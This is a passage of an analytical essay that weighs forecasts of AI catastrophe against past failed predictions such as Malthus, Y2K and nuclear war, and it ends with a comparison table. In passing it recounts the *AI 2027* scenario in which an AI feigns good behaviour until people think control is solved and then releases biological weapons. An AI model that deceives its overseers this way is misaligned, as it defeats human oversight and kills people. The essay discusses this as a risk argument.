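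Recht calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they plan to build. This is a good point about forecasts of capability, since a company that spends enough on building what was forecast can help make it happen, although money cannot guarantee it. The point applies much less well to forecasts that people will lose control of AI, because a loss of control is by definition something the developers did not plan. Recht says technologists want a machine that rules the Earth, but he doesn't quote any who say they want one.

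Warnings may even have sped up AI development. The Palladium essay says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to create AI laboratories. Marcus argues that talk of imminent superhuman AI gave the companies free publicity and persuaded the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. If these accounts are right, the warnings have so far brought the harm closer instead of averting it. But AI developers can also slow their own work, whereas no forecaster of famine could slow population growth.

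The other difference is that people might not get a second chance after a first AI catastrophe. India could change its farming after the bad harvests of 1965 and 1966, but if AI killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could correct the mistake. Nuclear war raises the same problem, but a nuclear weapon does not decide when to go off, and officers such as Petrov had a chance to doubt the alarm. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI behaves well until people think they have solved the problem, and then releases biological weapons.

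That story makes the control claim hard to refute, because it fits good behaviour as well as bad. Someone who believes it cannot consistently count incidents as evidence for the danger and dismiss their absence as a trick. Researchers more commonly expect less capable systems to make visible mistakes first, as Mythos 5 did, and that view can gain or lose support as incidents become more or less frequent.

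Sceptics reply that every failed warning claimed to be special. Ehrlich thought the world had passed a point that earlier generations had not, and many nuclear strategists thought the bomb had made history useless as a guide. The Palladium essay therefore argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should give an argument with no steps missing.

This is a fair demand, and the lack of a second test does not meet it. Having only one chance makes a catastrophe worse but no more likely. It justifies spending more on precautions at the same odds, as the town below the dam should, but it is not evidence that AI will escape control.

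The sceptics' comparison of AI with past panics is also no substitute for checking the claims. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had checked the danger and agreed that there was none. AI researchers have not reached such an agreement, and some of the most prominent are giving the warning. Their concern does not prove the danger is real, since many experts feared famine and nuclear war, but it is a reason to examine their arguments.

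### How each case matches

| Past case | Fit with the capability claim | Fit with the control claim | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malthus | Weak | Partial | Safety methods may have to keep improving as fast as AI does |
| *The Population Bomb* | Weak | Partial | AI's driver is still rising fast; automated safety research could play the part of the new wheat |
| *The Limits to Growth* | Partial | Partial | Growth may meet limits; as with pollution, companies do not bear the full cost of the harm |
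| Peak oil | Reversed | Weak | Sceptics who expected a plateau resemble Hubbert; no rising price pays for better control |
| Y2K | Weak | Partial | AI has no fixed date; developers can repair known faults but have no agreed repair for the whole problem |
| Climate | Strong | Partial | Computing power and ability have risen together; some early signs of control problems are visible |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Weak | Partial | Demand for AI is strong; governments might still restrain it |
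| Nuclear war | Weak | Strong | One event could be final, and nobody can measure the yearly risk well |
| Bubbles | Partial | Partial | A crash could delay AI by cutting investment; a long calm may not mean safety |
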